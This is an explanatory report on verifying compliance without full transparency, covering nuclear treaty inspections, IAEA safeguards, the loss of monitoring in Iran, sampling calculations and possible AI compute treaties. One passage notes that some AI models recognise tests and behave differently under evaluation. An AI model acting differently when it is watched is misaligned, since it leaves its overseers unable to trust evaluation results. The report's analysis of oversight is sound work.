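# Verification Without Full Transparency in Arms Control, Regulation and AI

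## What verification is, and how it differs from transparency

Verification means collecting evidence to judge whether a party follows a stated rule. The party may be a state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons, a chemical manufacturer, a bank or an AI developer. Nearly all of them have something they may legitimately keep secret, such as the layout of an air base or the recipe for a product, so inspectors must judge compliance with only partial access.

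Verification is distinct from transparency, monitoring and declarations. Transparency means making information available to other parties or the public, whether or not any rule requires a check. Monitoring means gathering observations by camera, satellite or visit, and it becomes verification only when somebody compares the observations with a rule. A declaration is the inspected party's formal statement of what it has and does, which inspectors then test.

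Bank supervision is an everyday example of verification without public transparency. An examiner from the supervising authority reads loan files, internal risk reports and board minutes, and decides whether the bank meets the rules on capital and lending. Depositors see almost none of this material. In the United States even the examiner's rating of the bank stays confidential, and the public usually learns of a problem only when the authority issues a formal order. How well examiners do the job is a separate question, but their checks don't depend on public disclosure. Transparency can also exist without verification, since a company may publish two hundred pages about its safety practices that no outsider ever checks.

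### Who does the checking

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out checks, called safeguards, that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. In a foreword to *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), a report from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the UN Secretary-General called that convention's verification arrangements the most far-reaching ever made for a disarmament agreement.

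The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, verified their missile treaties directly, without an international agency. Under some of the treaties, each side simply watched the other with satellites and presumably spies, as Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recounts. Diplomats call a state's own satellites and sensors its national technical means. Under other treaties, the two sides also declared the number, type and location of their weapons and sent inspectors to check the declarations. These inspections depend on continuing goodwill. Inspections under New START, the most recent of these treaties, stopped on 1 April 2020, and Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(11) Nuclear Disarmament Verifications* (2024) still listed them as suspended.

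Inside a country, checking takes three main forms. A government inspector, such as a food or factory inspector, works for a public authority and visits companies to check them. A third-party auditor is a private body that checks a company against a standard, usually for a fee. A resident examiner works for the authority but is stationed at the company for months or years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps such officials at nuclear power plants.

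### From rule to response

All these bodies work through roughly the same sequence: a rule, a declaration, a check, a discrepancy, a judgement and a response. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, the rule is that a state that joined as a country without nuclear weapons may not make them. The state declares how much nuclear material it has on its territory and where. Inspectors visit, measure the material and review recordings from the cameras they left behind. If the state declares 100 kg of plutonium in one store and the inspectors measure 97 kg, they have found a discrepancy. This doesn't prove a violation, because instruments err, clerks mistype, and some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes. Somebody has to judge which explanation fits the evidence, and somebody, often in a different body, has to decide how to respond.

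Inspectors can test whether a declaration is correct (the store holds what the state listed) and complete (the state listed everything). For a state that has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, the IAEA's safeguards glossary divides this work into three aims: detecting the removal of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The last is by far the hardest because nobody has told the inspectors where to look.

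Even a thorough check may miss a violation. The same glossary says that absolute assurance is "not possible" and offers "credible assurances" instead. The agency's most favourable verdict on a country, which it calls the broader conclusion, is also limited. Hiroshima for Global Peace reports that the agency finds "no indication" that the state has diverted declared material, which falls short of proof that it has not.

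Detection must also come in time. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding a secret programme. They have about an 83% chance of finding it before it produces a weapon if that takes five years, but only 30% if it takes one. The aim is partly to deter the attempt, and the IAEA expects the risk of early detection to do this, though it describes the strength of the effect as essentially impossible to quantify.

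How much doubt to tolerate is a political decision, and disagreement over it helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Early that year Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year under such a ban, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical expert, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

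The later record is better than that beginning suggests. Baker reviewed three families of nuclear agreements (on the spread of weapons, US and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and testing) and found that the strongest widely used verification system in each has had no known major failure. Weaker earlier systems did fail, most seriously when inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear sites and missed undeclared ones. However, the record would not include a violation that nobody caught, and the strong systems have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating.

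### Why access is so hard to agree

States accept less inspection than its effectiveness might suggest because it can conflict with their other interests. In a 2019 resolution, the United Nations General Assembly said that verification of nuclear disarmament must be balanced against legitimate concerns about sovereignty, security, safety and the spread of weapons knowledge. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) turned that balance into a theory of when agreements are possible.

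An arms race costs both sides money that a deal would save, yet such deals are rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. The two political scientists think this explanation is incomplete, because a state could always prove it was complying by letting the other side inspect. They conclude that inspections must be dangerous even for a state that has nothing illegal to hide.

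Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In each period secret arming costs the cheat *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the monitor detects it with probability τ. If it has succeeded, the rival learns of it anyway, since a newly armed state wants others to know. Write *G* for what the cheat gains by becoming armed, compared with being in the position of a punished cheat, and *S* for the value that the deal saves both sides, which is also the most that the cheat can lose if the deal collapses. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, the deal deters cheating when

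[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the chance that cheating is detected multiplied by the largest possible penalty, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. With the invented values *S* = 10, *G* = 60, *k* = 1 and λ = 0.10, the monitor needs a detection probability of at least 44% per period. If the cheat can arm faster, so that λ = 0.15, the required probability rises to 76%. A state with an advanced nuclear industry therefore needs closer monitoring than one without, even if the two are equally honest.

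That inequality sets a minimum level of openness to the monitor (not to the public), which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum. Inspectors who enter a base to look for banned missiles may learn where its defences are weak, and the more they learn, the better the monitoring state would do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, that state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. The inspected state foresees this and refuses the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum openness needed to deter cheating is no higher than the safe maximum. Where inspections reveal a lot of other military information, no level of openness satisfies both conditions.

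In the model, if inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing else, a deal would always be available, even with imperfect monitoring and no matter how tempting it was to cheat. On this account, the risk that inspections will reveal other secrets blocks agreement more than the temptation to cheat does.

The historical cases fit reasonably well. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them, so the limits needed no inspections. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1980s the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms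 itself. The 1987 treaty had narrower rules. At one factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing those programmes and protecting his life. The United States was then helping people who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. He obstructed inspections mostly at the palaces and the security office. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

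The strength of this evidence is debatable. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure includes all arming in those races, whether or not the trade-off caused it. They chose the cases for variety, and archival evidence cannot settle their claim that the Iraq War would not have happened without the trade-off. Other scholars blame domestic politics for most failed negotiations. The reply is that hawks at home can block a treaty only because the other side refuses inspections strict enough to satisfy them, which seems plausible for some of the talks and hard to test for the rest. The basic model also leaves out false alarms, in which checks signal a violation where there is none. A modest rate of false alarms would not change the results, but a high rate would make any deal harder to sustain,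 since a state that complied might still be punished.

The theory suggests a way around the problem. A third party, like a bank examiner, could receive all the access it needs and report only whether the state complies. Both sides would have to trust it. The inspected state's rival may doubt that the monitor would report any cheating it found, and the inspected state may fear that spies have infiltrated the monitor, as American intelligence reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

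### Missile silos and fermenters

The gap between the minimum and the maximum is much wider for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later traced this difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use of a technology from a civilian one, and it determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else an inspector would see.

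Missile silos do well on both counts. A silo is large, stays where it is and has no peaceful purpose, and a satellite can count it without revealing anything about the owner's tanks or car factories. Fermenters do badly. A fermenter may brew beer, grow a vaccine or produce a biological weapon, and as War on the Rocks notes, the plant around it may contain valuable commercial processes that have nothing to do with weapons. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing system of verification. This is only partly because of the technology. Governments also disagreed over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, though those disagreements would have been easier to settle if fermenters were as easy to verify as silos.

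The two properties combine in four ways, and past agreements differ accordingly:

| | Few uses, kept apart from other activity | Many uses across the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: satellites sufficed for the first limits | Warships: states relied on their own intelligence and kept inspectors out |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections because these exposed little else | Biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements, and none with strong verification |

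A technology can move from one cell to another. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, but in 1972 they signed a first limit, SALT I. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, but Soviet missiles had also become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from similar pads. By the end of the decade it was putting its missiles into hardened silos, while still launching spacecraft from well-known open sites.

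### Who is hidden in the case of AI

The state is the most familiar of the three hidden parties in AI. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical treaty that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, the computing work that goes into an AI model. Data centres are like missile silos in some ways. They are big, draw a great deal of power and depend on a small number of chip suppliers. But one cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military work, and a monitor who studied its logs could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Baker is fairly hopeful. He argues that the remaining difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed, if engineers develop ways to check chips that protect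 private data and states start early with a limited system they can later expand. Nobody yet knows whether such methods would work against a hostile government.

The second party with secrets to protect is a company, which wants to keep its model designs, training methods and customer data from competitors and thieves. It worries about them more than about an air strike. It also answers to a national government, which can compel access in a way that no state can compel another. Embedded evaluators now carry out some checks of this kind. They are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems.

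The third is the AI model itself, where the analogy with arms control starts to fail. A state that cheats knows what it is hiding, and full access to its files and buildings would reveal it. The developer of a large model has full access to it, but can read every number in it and still be unable to tell how it will act in a new situation. Assessors therefore rely heavily on testing behaviour, but some models can recognise a test and may behave differently because of it, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

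## Deciding what to count, and keeping track of it between visits

Before inspectors can check a promise to keep a nuclear programme peaceful, someone has to translate it into objects they can find, count and compare with a list. Negotiators usually choose a proxy that is easier to observe than the thing they worry about. If the proxy is too loose, a state can defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording, but checking an exact one may require more access than the state will give.

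### Launchers, warheads and total bans

American and Soviet negotiators in the early 1970s worried about warheads, but SALT I froze the number of launchers because satellites could photograph silos and the launch tubes of submarines under construction, but not warheads inside missiles. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile, so their arsenals grew for years while the launcher totals stayed within the limits.

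START I, signed in 1991, narrowed this gap with a counting rule. Each launcher counted as a fixed number of warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, so counting launchers gave an upper limit on deployed warheads but not necessarily the true number. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the warheads actually deployed.

Suppose a country has 100 missiles that can each carry three warheads, and has loaded each with one. Under SALT I it has 100 launchers. Under START I, if the agreed number for that missile is three, it has 300 warheads. Under New START it has 100 warheads. The New START figure is the most accurate, but an inspector has to look at the top of a missile to check it.

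The difference was large in practice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* reported the first New START figures, which gave the United States 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia 1,537 warheads on 521. The United States was 69% ahead in launchers but only 17% ahead in warheads. Even the warhead totals were partly fictional, because each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The treaty used this rule because bombers normally have no nuclear weapons aboard for an inspector to count.

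The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. After that, none were permitted, so a single such missile was a violation and inspectors did not need to know how many others existed. The treaty also banned flight tests, which are hard to hide, and without them an army slowly loses confidence in its missiles. The ban still depended on agreement about which missiles it covered, and a missile's range cannot be seen from the outside. The later dispute over a Russian cruise missile was about its range.

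### How New START worked

New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspectors can't check a total like that directly, since they would have to count every missile in the country at the same moment. Instead, they checked individual entries in the list of weapons and locations that each government declared. The first list was due within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the two sides updated it every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

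Every missile and heavy bomber on the list had a unique identifier, a serial number that its owner applied. An inspector who found a missile with no number, or with a number listed at another base, could identify a discrepancy without knowing the national total. Identifiers give a numerical limit some of the advantage of a total ban, because any missile not on the list is forbidden. The weak point is that a cheat could paint the same number on two missiles, and inspectors would notice only if they saw both. American laboratories had developed tags with a random pattern of reflective particles that nobody could reproduce, but New START relied on ordinary serial numbers.

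Weapons also move between updates, so each country notified the other when a missile went to a repair plant, a new missile left the factory, or a bomber spent more than 24 hours outside its home country. The two countries exchanged 1,800 of these notifications in the first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

To test the lists and notifications, each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots. At a missile base, an inspection went roughly like this:

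1. The American team announced at least 32 hours ahead that it was coming to Russia, but did not say which base it would visit.
2. After landing, the team named the base, which then had to stop moving missiles in or out.
3. Officers at the base told the team how many warheads each of their deployed missiles carried.
4. The team chose one missile.
5. The crew exposed the front of that missile with a cover over each warhead, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes.

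The base had to give a number for every missile before it learned which one the team would choose, so a false number for any of them risked being caught. The size of that risk depended on the sampling. The covers hid the design of the warheads, which the treaty did not limit. If the crew said one of the covered objects was not a nuclear warhead, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

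Inspectors also had to know which weapons no longer counted. In the treaty's first year, the United States held a special exhibition to show Russian officials that its B-1B bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, a 2012 US State Department document, explains that satellites provided a further check on all of this. If a satellite had photographed a missile away from any declared site, the country that owned it would have had trouble explaining it, regardless of what it had listed.

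By early 2021 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, or about six a day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. Inspections had stopped in the spring of 2020, after nine full treaty years with a total quota of 324, so both sides had used nearly every visit they were allowed. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, and inspectors did not count them.

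### What ended with the treaty

The coronavirus pandemic caused the halt in 2020, but politics prolonged it. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022, complaining that its own inspectors lacked equal access to the United States. It also reported that Russia later called off a meeting of the commission that handled disputes under the treaty. The State Department first accused Russia of violating the treaty in January 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Russia announced the next month that it was suspending its participation and had stopped sending notifications by March, as the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* records. Washington called this unlawful and stopped sending its own notifications in June. The treaty expired on 5 February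 2026.

An old count remains good evidence for a while, because loading hundreds of extra warheads takes time, but it becomes weaker each year. When the State Department made its accusation, it still judged that Russia had probably been under the limit of 1,550 warheads at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess was too small to matter militarily. But it could no longer verify the number precisely, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Steven Pifer, a Stanford specialist quoted in Kelemen (2023), expected a longer gap to raise doubts about whether the treaty could still deter cheating.

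Both countries can still count silos, submarines and bombers from space, but they can no longer check how many warheads a particular missile carries, follow a numbered missile from factory to base, or go inside a converted bomber to confirm that it cannot carry nuclear weapons. Losing the warhead count is the most serious, because many missiles carry fewer warheads than they could, and a crew can add more without any construction visible to satellites. Satellites still monitor the two arsenals, but since February 2026 there has been no limit to verify them against.

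### Factory gates, seals and cameras

Even when New START worked well, inspectors were absent from any given base on almost every day of the year. Nuclear safeguards need closer attention, because even a few kilograms of material matter and someone can move them in an afternoon. Once inspectors have counted something, they try to keep an unbroken record, called continuity of knowledge, that nobody has moved or changed it. Without it, they would have to measure everything again at each visit.

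One way to keep track of missiles is to watch the only gate through which they can leave the factory. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km east of Moscow, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The treaty allowed this monitoring for up to 13 years. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and it continued to assemble the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked very similar. Any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through the monitored gate. The inspectors measured large loads, could X-ray part of a missile inside its canister, and could ask the factory to open a small number of canisters each year. They did not need to see the production line. The arrangement could show only that this factory was not shipping banned missiles. It would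 not have detected missiles made at an undeclared factory elsewhere.

Nuclear inspectors more often seal a container and leave. A tag identifies an item, and a seal shows whether anybody has opened it. For decades the IAEA's standard seal was a coin-sized metal cap that closed over the ends of a wire threaded through a container's lid. Before each cap went into use, technicians marked the inside and photographed the marks. When inspectors removed the cap, they sent it to Vienna to be compared with the photographs, so a thief could not just fit a new one. Some newer seals pass light through a loop of optical fibre and record the time of every interruption. Inspectors can read this record on the spot.

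Inspectors use cameras where seals won't work, such as in a hall where workers have to move containers. The cameras take pictures at intervals shorter than the time needed to remove a heavy container. Seals on the camera's housing and digital signatures on the images make tampering easier to detect.

A broken seal proves only that the record has been interrupted. A forklift may have cut the wire, a worker may have opened the container to stop a leak, or somebody may have removed the plutonium. Inspectors check the relevant camera images and measure the contents again. If one seal is broken in a store of 100 sealed containers, they can remeasure only that container. An intact seal doesn't show that the right material was inside when the inspectors closed the lid, or that nobody has cut through the back of the container.

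Inspectors verify spent reactor fuel before it is sealed in a thick storage cask, because checking each piece afterwards is very difficult. They prepared to do this at Iran's Bushehr power plant in October 2026, ahead of a transfer to a new dry store expected in 2027, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's Persian version of the agency's latest report on the country.

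### How inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran limited its nuclear work and accepted far more monitoring than ordinary safeguards require. The United States left the agreement in 2018. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring measures, including the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and broader access.

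Inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants and could measure the uranium there, but they lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich it. Cameras in these workshops kept recording for a time, but Iran kept the recordings. According to the International Crisis Group, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned its board in 2021 that Iran's failure to give access to the monitoring equipment was "seriously compromising" continuity of knowledge. Iran had 27 cameras removed in June 2022, after the board criticised it.

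From then on the agency had a good record of Iran's uranium but a poor one of its centrifuges. A country with an unknown number of centrifuges could install some of them in an undeclared plant. Reinstalling the cameras would not have shown what the workshops had made while they were gone.

The uranium record lasted until 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined on 22 June. Inspectors stopped work when the attacks started, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all of them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the war began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Uranium for weapons is usually enriched to about 90%, which is a short technical step from 60%. Grossi has said that the 60% material could be enough for as many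 as ten bombs.

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The figure for the other 8 kg came from Iran's own information and from estimates based on the past operation of its plants. News reports still describe 440.9 kg as Iran's stockpile, but the number applies to a single day in June 2025.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*.

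After Grossi and Iran's foreign minister reached an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, inspectors were able to visit undamaged sites again, including the Tehran research reactor, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) reported. They did not get into the bombed sites, and Iran did not submit the special report on the location and condition of its material that its safeguards agreement requires after an event like the bombing. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on the stockpile.

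In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 60%. The vehicles may have been clearing rubble or moving uranium, but the images could not show which. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a second round of strikes.

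In June 2026 the IAEA wrote that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. Later that month the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that left the uranium to be dealt with in a final agreement, partly by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. Donald Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

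The agency's most recent report, dated 13 November 2026, showed little change. Apart from Bushehr, where inspectors worked in September and October, the agency had received no information about Iran's declared sites or material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency could not verify the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. It formally judged that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to let inspectors return to the bombed sites and accused it of "stonewalling".

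The double negative in the agency's judgement is deliberate, because the agency has not found that Iran diverted uranium to a weapon. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock remained where it had been before the war, near Isfahan. That may well be right, but nobody has confirmed it by measurement. If inspectors return, they will have to start from a new Iranian declaration and measure everything again, possibly in damaged tunnels. If they found 400 kg of the 60% uranium, they would have to judge whether the missing 40.9 kg was under the rubble or in another building.

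Iran objects that inspections cannot resume normally while it is under threat of attack. In a letter the agency received in November, the government cited the American president's repeated public threats against its nuclear sites. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Iran's deputy foreign minister said the request to inspect damaged buildings was probably meant to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*.

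Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is unusually sharp here, because inspectors need to know where the uranium is and that same information would help anyone planning to bomb it. Iran therefore has a reason to refuse even if it has diverted nothing. But the security argument cannot explain the whole history, because Iran reduced access four years before the first strikes and has also kept inspectors out of the Tehran research reactor, which the agency lists as unaffected by the strikes of June 2025. Grossi has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account and to restore access in stages, but Iran now wants a wider political settlement first.

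### Comparing treaties

The 2015 Iran agreement and New START were among the most closely verified arms control agreements ever made. In *Trust but Quantify*, which followed a research event in April 2026, Wan, Miars and colleagues quantified how closely such agreements are verified. They used Uppsala University's data on 31 agreements and asked whether governments build stronger verification for more dangerous weapons.

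Their score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six variables: the number of verification mechanisms, how deep the inspectors' access goes, whether the inspectors are independent of the parties, whether inspections happen automatically, whether the agreement provides for satellites and similar national means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. These are the highest scores, and the others that they discuss:

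| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran agreement | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk ones, so danger does seem to matter, but it doesn't explain the exceptions well. Biological weapons can be extremely dangerous, yet their treaty is near the bottom of the table, while Open Skies scored above the average for high-risk agreements. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explains these outliers better. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks from the other and had equal reason to do so, whereas agreements among many states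 tend to have weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting requirements to be much easier to introduce than deep access to systems or training data.

The ranking depends partly on the weights the researchers chose. They gave the number of mechanisms and the depth of access the most weight, at 2.0 each, followed by automatic inspections and coverage of the weapon's life, at 1.5 each. Independence and satellites count for less. The researchers are open about this, and their online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes. Their political explanation has less support than the scores, because none of the six variables measures politics. It is their reading of a few odd cases, and at least one of these could instead be explained by the fact that a fermenter is much harder to verify than a missile silo, whoever is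 negotiating.

The score also measures an agreement's provisions, whether or not anyone carries them out. New START gets 56.84, although nobody conducted an inspection during its last five years and ten months. None of the four highest-scoring agreements is still in operation. START I ran its full term and was eventually replaced by New START, but the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, the Iran agreement is defunct, and New START has no successor.

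## Working out how many inspections are enough

The United States lowered its demand for yearly inspections under a complete nuclear test ban several times before asking for seven in February 1963. It had suggested 20 in 1960, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, President Kennedy (1963) described a later American demand for 12 to 20, which had since fallen to between eight and ten. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960, none in late 1961, and two or three in December 1962.

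Part of the remaining gap came from a misunderstanding. Khrushchev thought Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had offered to accept two to four inspections. Dean maintained he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to take place in areas without earthquakes. The conversations were informal and had no interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of its official history.

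A technical case for either number would start with how many tremors seismologists could not identify. Suppose the Soviet Union had 100 of these each year and inspectors visited some of them at random. A single secret test would have a 7% chance of a visit under the American proposal of seven inspections a year and a 3% chance under the Soviet proposal of three. If Moscow tested once a year for ten years, the chance of at least one visit to a test site would be 52% under the American proposal and 26% under the Soviet one. But if better instruments cut the unidentified tremors to ten a year, even three inspections would give a 30% chance of reaching a single test.

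Americans disagreed about how far seismology had advanced. Their government argued that it needed seven inspections because the Soviet Union could hide underground tests of less than five kilotons. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, published that March, argued that recent advances made this demand look unwarranted. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought too little was known about Soviet earthquakes for automatic seismic stations to replace inspectors.

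Moscow saw each additional visit mainly as an opportunity for spying. Khrushchev told Kennedy that inspections were unnecessary and that he was offering two or three only to get an agreement. In April, the United States and Britain proposed what was believed to be a total of 30 inspections over seven years, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. That averaged just over four a year, about one more than Khrushchev's highest offer. In July he withdrew his consent to any inspections. Seismologists could have estimated the chance of detection for each number of inspections, but they could not have determined how much risk of spying was worth accepting.

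### How the IAEA sets its targets

The IAEA carried out more than 2,000 inspections in 1987 and could not negotiate each one. It works from general targets for the amount of material that matters, the time available to detect a loss, and the probability of detecting it.

The amount is the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses during manufacture, so it is larger than the smallest amount that could explode. Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. That is between ten and eleven significant quantities. A shortfall of 40.9 kg of the enriched uranium would be almost exactly one significant quantity.

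The time target depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. When the agency estimates this time, it assumes the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Target for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
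| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The one-month target for separated plutonium is longer than the estimated time it is based on. A well-prepared state could finish the weapon's parts in less than a month, though it would still have to assemble them.

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the IAEA's outside advisers recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95%, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. Like the number of test-ban inspections, these percentages reflect a judgement about how much doubt is acceptable.

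Some specialists think the 8 kg figure is too high. James Lovett, a former IAEA official, wrote in Physics and Society (1990) that 2 to 3 kg of plutonium might be enough for a bomb with a reflector, a shell that bounces neutrons back into the core. But he thought 8 kg was cautious for a simple design, because it makes no allowance for the impurities in plutonium from civilian reactors.

### Checking some of the items

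Suppose a store contains 100 cans, each declared to hold 1 kg of plutonium. To divert one significant quantity, the state must replace the contents of eight cans. Inspectors want to know how many cans they must open to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the eight.

Let *N* be the number of cans, *r* the number that the state must falsify, *n* the number that inspectors check and β the chance of missing the diversion that they will accept. If they choose at random, each can has a probability of *n*/*N* of being in the sample. A falsified can therefore escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and all *r* of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*. Setting this equal to β and solving for *n* gives the sampling formula:

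*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*r*))

With *N* = 100, *r* = 8 and β = 0.1, inspectors need to check about 25 cans. If a single can held enough plutonium for a bomb, *r* would be 1 and they would need to check 90.

| Chance of detecting the diversion | Checks if the state must falsify 8 of 100 | Checks if it must falsify only 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 50 |
| 90% | 25 | 90 |
| 95% | 31 | 95 |
| 99% | 44 | 99 |

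The choice of significant quantity affects the workload as much as the choice of probability does. If 2 kg is enough for a bomb, the state has to falsify only two cans, and inspectors must check 68 to keep a 90% chance of catching it.

Inspectors also need a larger sample in a larger store. They are looking for a fixed number of falsified cans, and eight are harder to find among 1,000 than among 100. With 1,000 cans, they need about 250 checks. An opinion poll, by contrast, can use about the same sample size in Belgium as in Brazil because it estimates a proportion.

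This helps explain how New START could work with so few inspections. Inspectors could check the warheads on one missile at each of ten inspections a year. If they chose at random and one Russian missile in 50 carried undeclared warheads, they had an 18% chance of finding such a missile within a year. If one in five did, the chance was 89%. A few extra warheads would hardly have changed the military balance, and even a small sample would probably have caught cheating large enough to change it.

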